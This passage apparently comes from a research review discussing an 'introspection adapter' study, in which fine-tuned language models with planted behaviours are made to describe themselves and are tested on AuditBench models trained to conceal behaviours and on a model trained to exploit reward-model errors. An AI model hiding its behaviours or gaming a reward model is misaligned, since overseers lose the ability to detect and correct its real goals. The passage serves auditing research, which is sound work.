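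In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) came closer to a decoder trained across models with known goals. They fine-tuned 682 copies of a language model to show known behaviours, such as playing down fire risks or making mistakes only when asked to correct spelling. Then they trained a single adapter, a small addition to the weights, that makes a copy describe its own behaviour when asked. The adapter could work on all the copies because they started from the same model. It changes the model, and the researchers read the model's answers, so strictly speaking it doesn't decode recorded activations.

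On AuditBench, an investigator using such an adapter identified the planted behaviour in 59% of cases, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. This transfer is impressive because the AuditBench models had learned their behaviours in other ways and had also learned not to reveal them. But the adapter often reported behaviours from its own training that the model being tested didn't have.

As with the oracles, constant traits were harder to report. When Shenoy and colleagues added a behaviour to a model after training the adapter, the model described it in 22% to 26% of answers. When the behaviour was already in the base model, and so in every copy used for training, the model described it in 8% to 10% of answers. That is better than the 0% without an adapter, but a goal shared by all the training copies would be easy to miss.

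Their most relevant test used a model that other researchers had trained to exploit the errors of a reward model, a program that scores answers in training. The model had learned odd habits that the reward model supposedly favoured. It reported 16 of 52 such habits with the adapter and 2 without. It never mentioned the goal behind all of them, which was to get high scores from the reward model.

The adapter had not been trained on that question. Each label described the behaviour that the researchers had planted in a copy, and nothing in the training data distinguished a habit from the reason for it. To label the reason, researchers would need some copies that have the 52 habits because the reward model favours them and others that have the same habits for their own sake. They could check which is which by changing what the copies believe the reward model favours.
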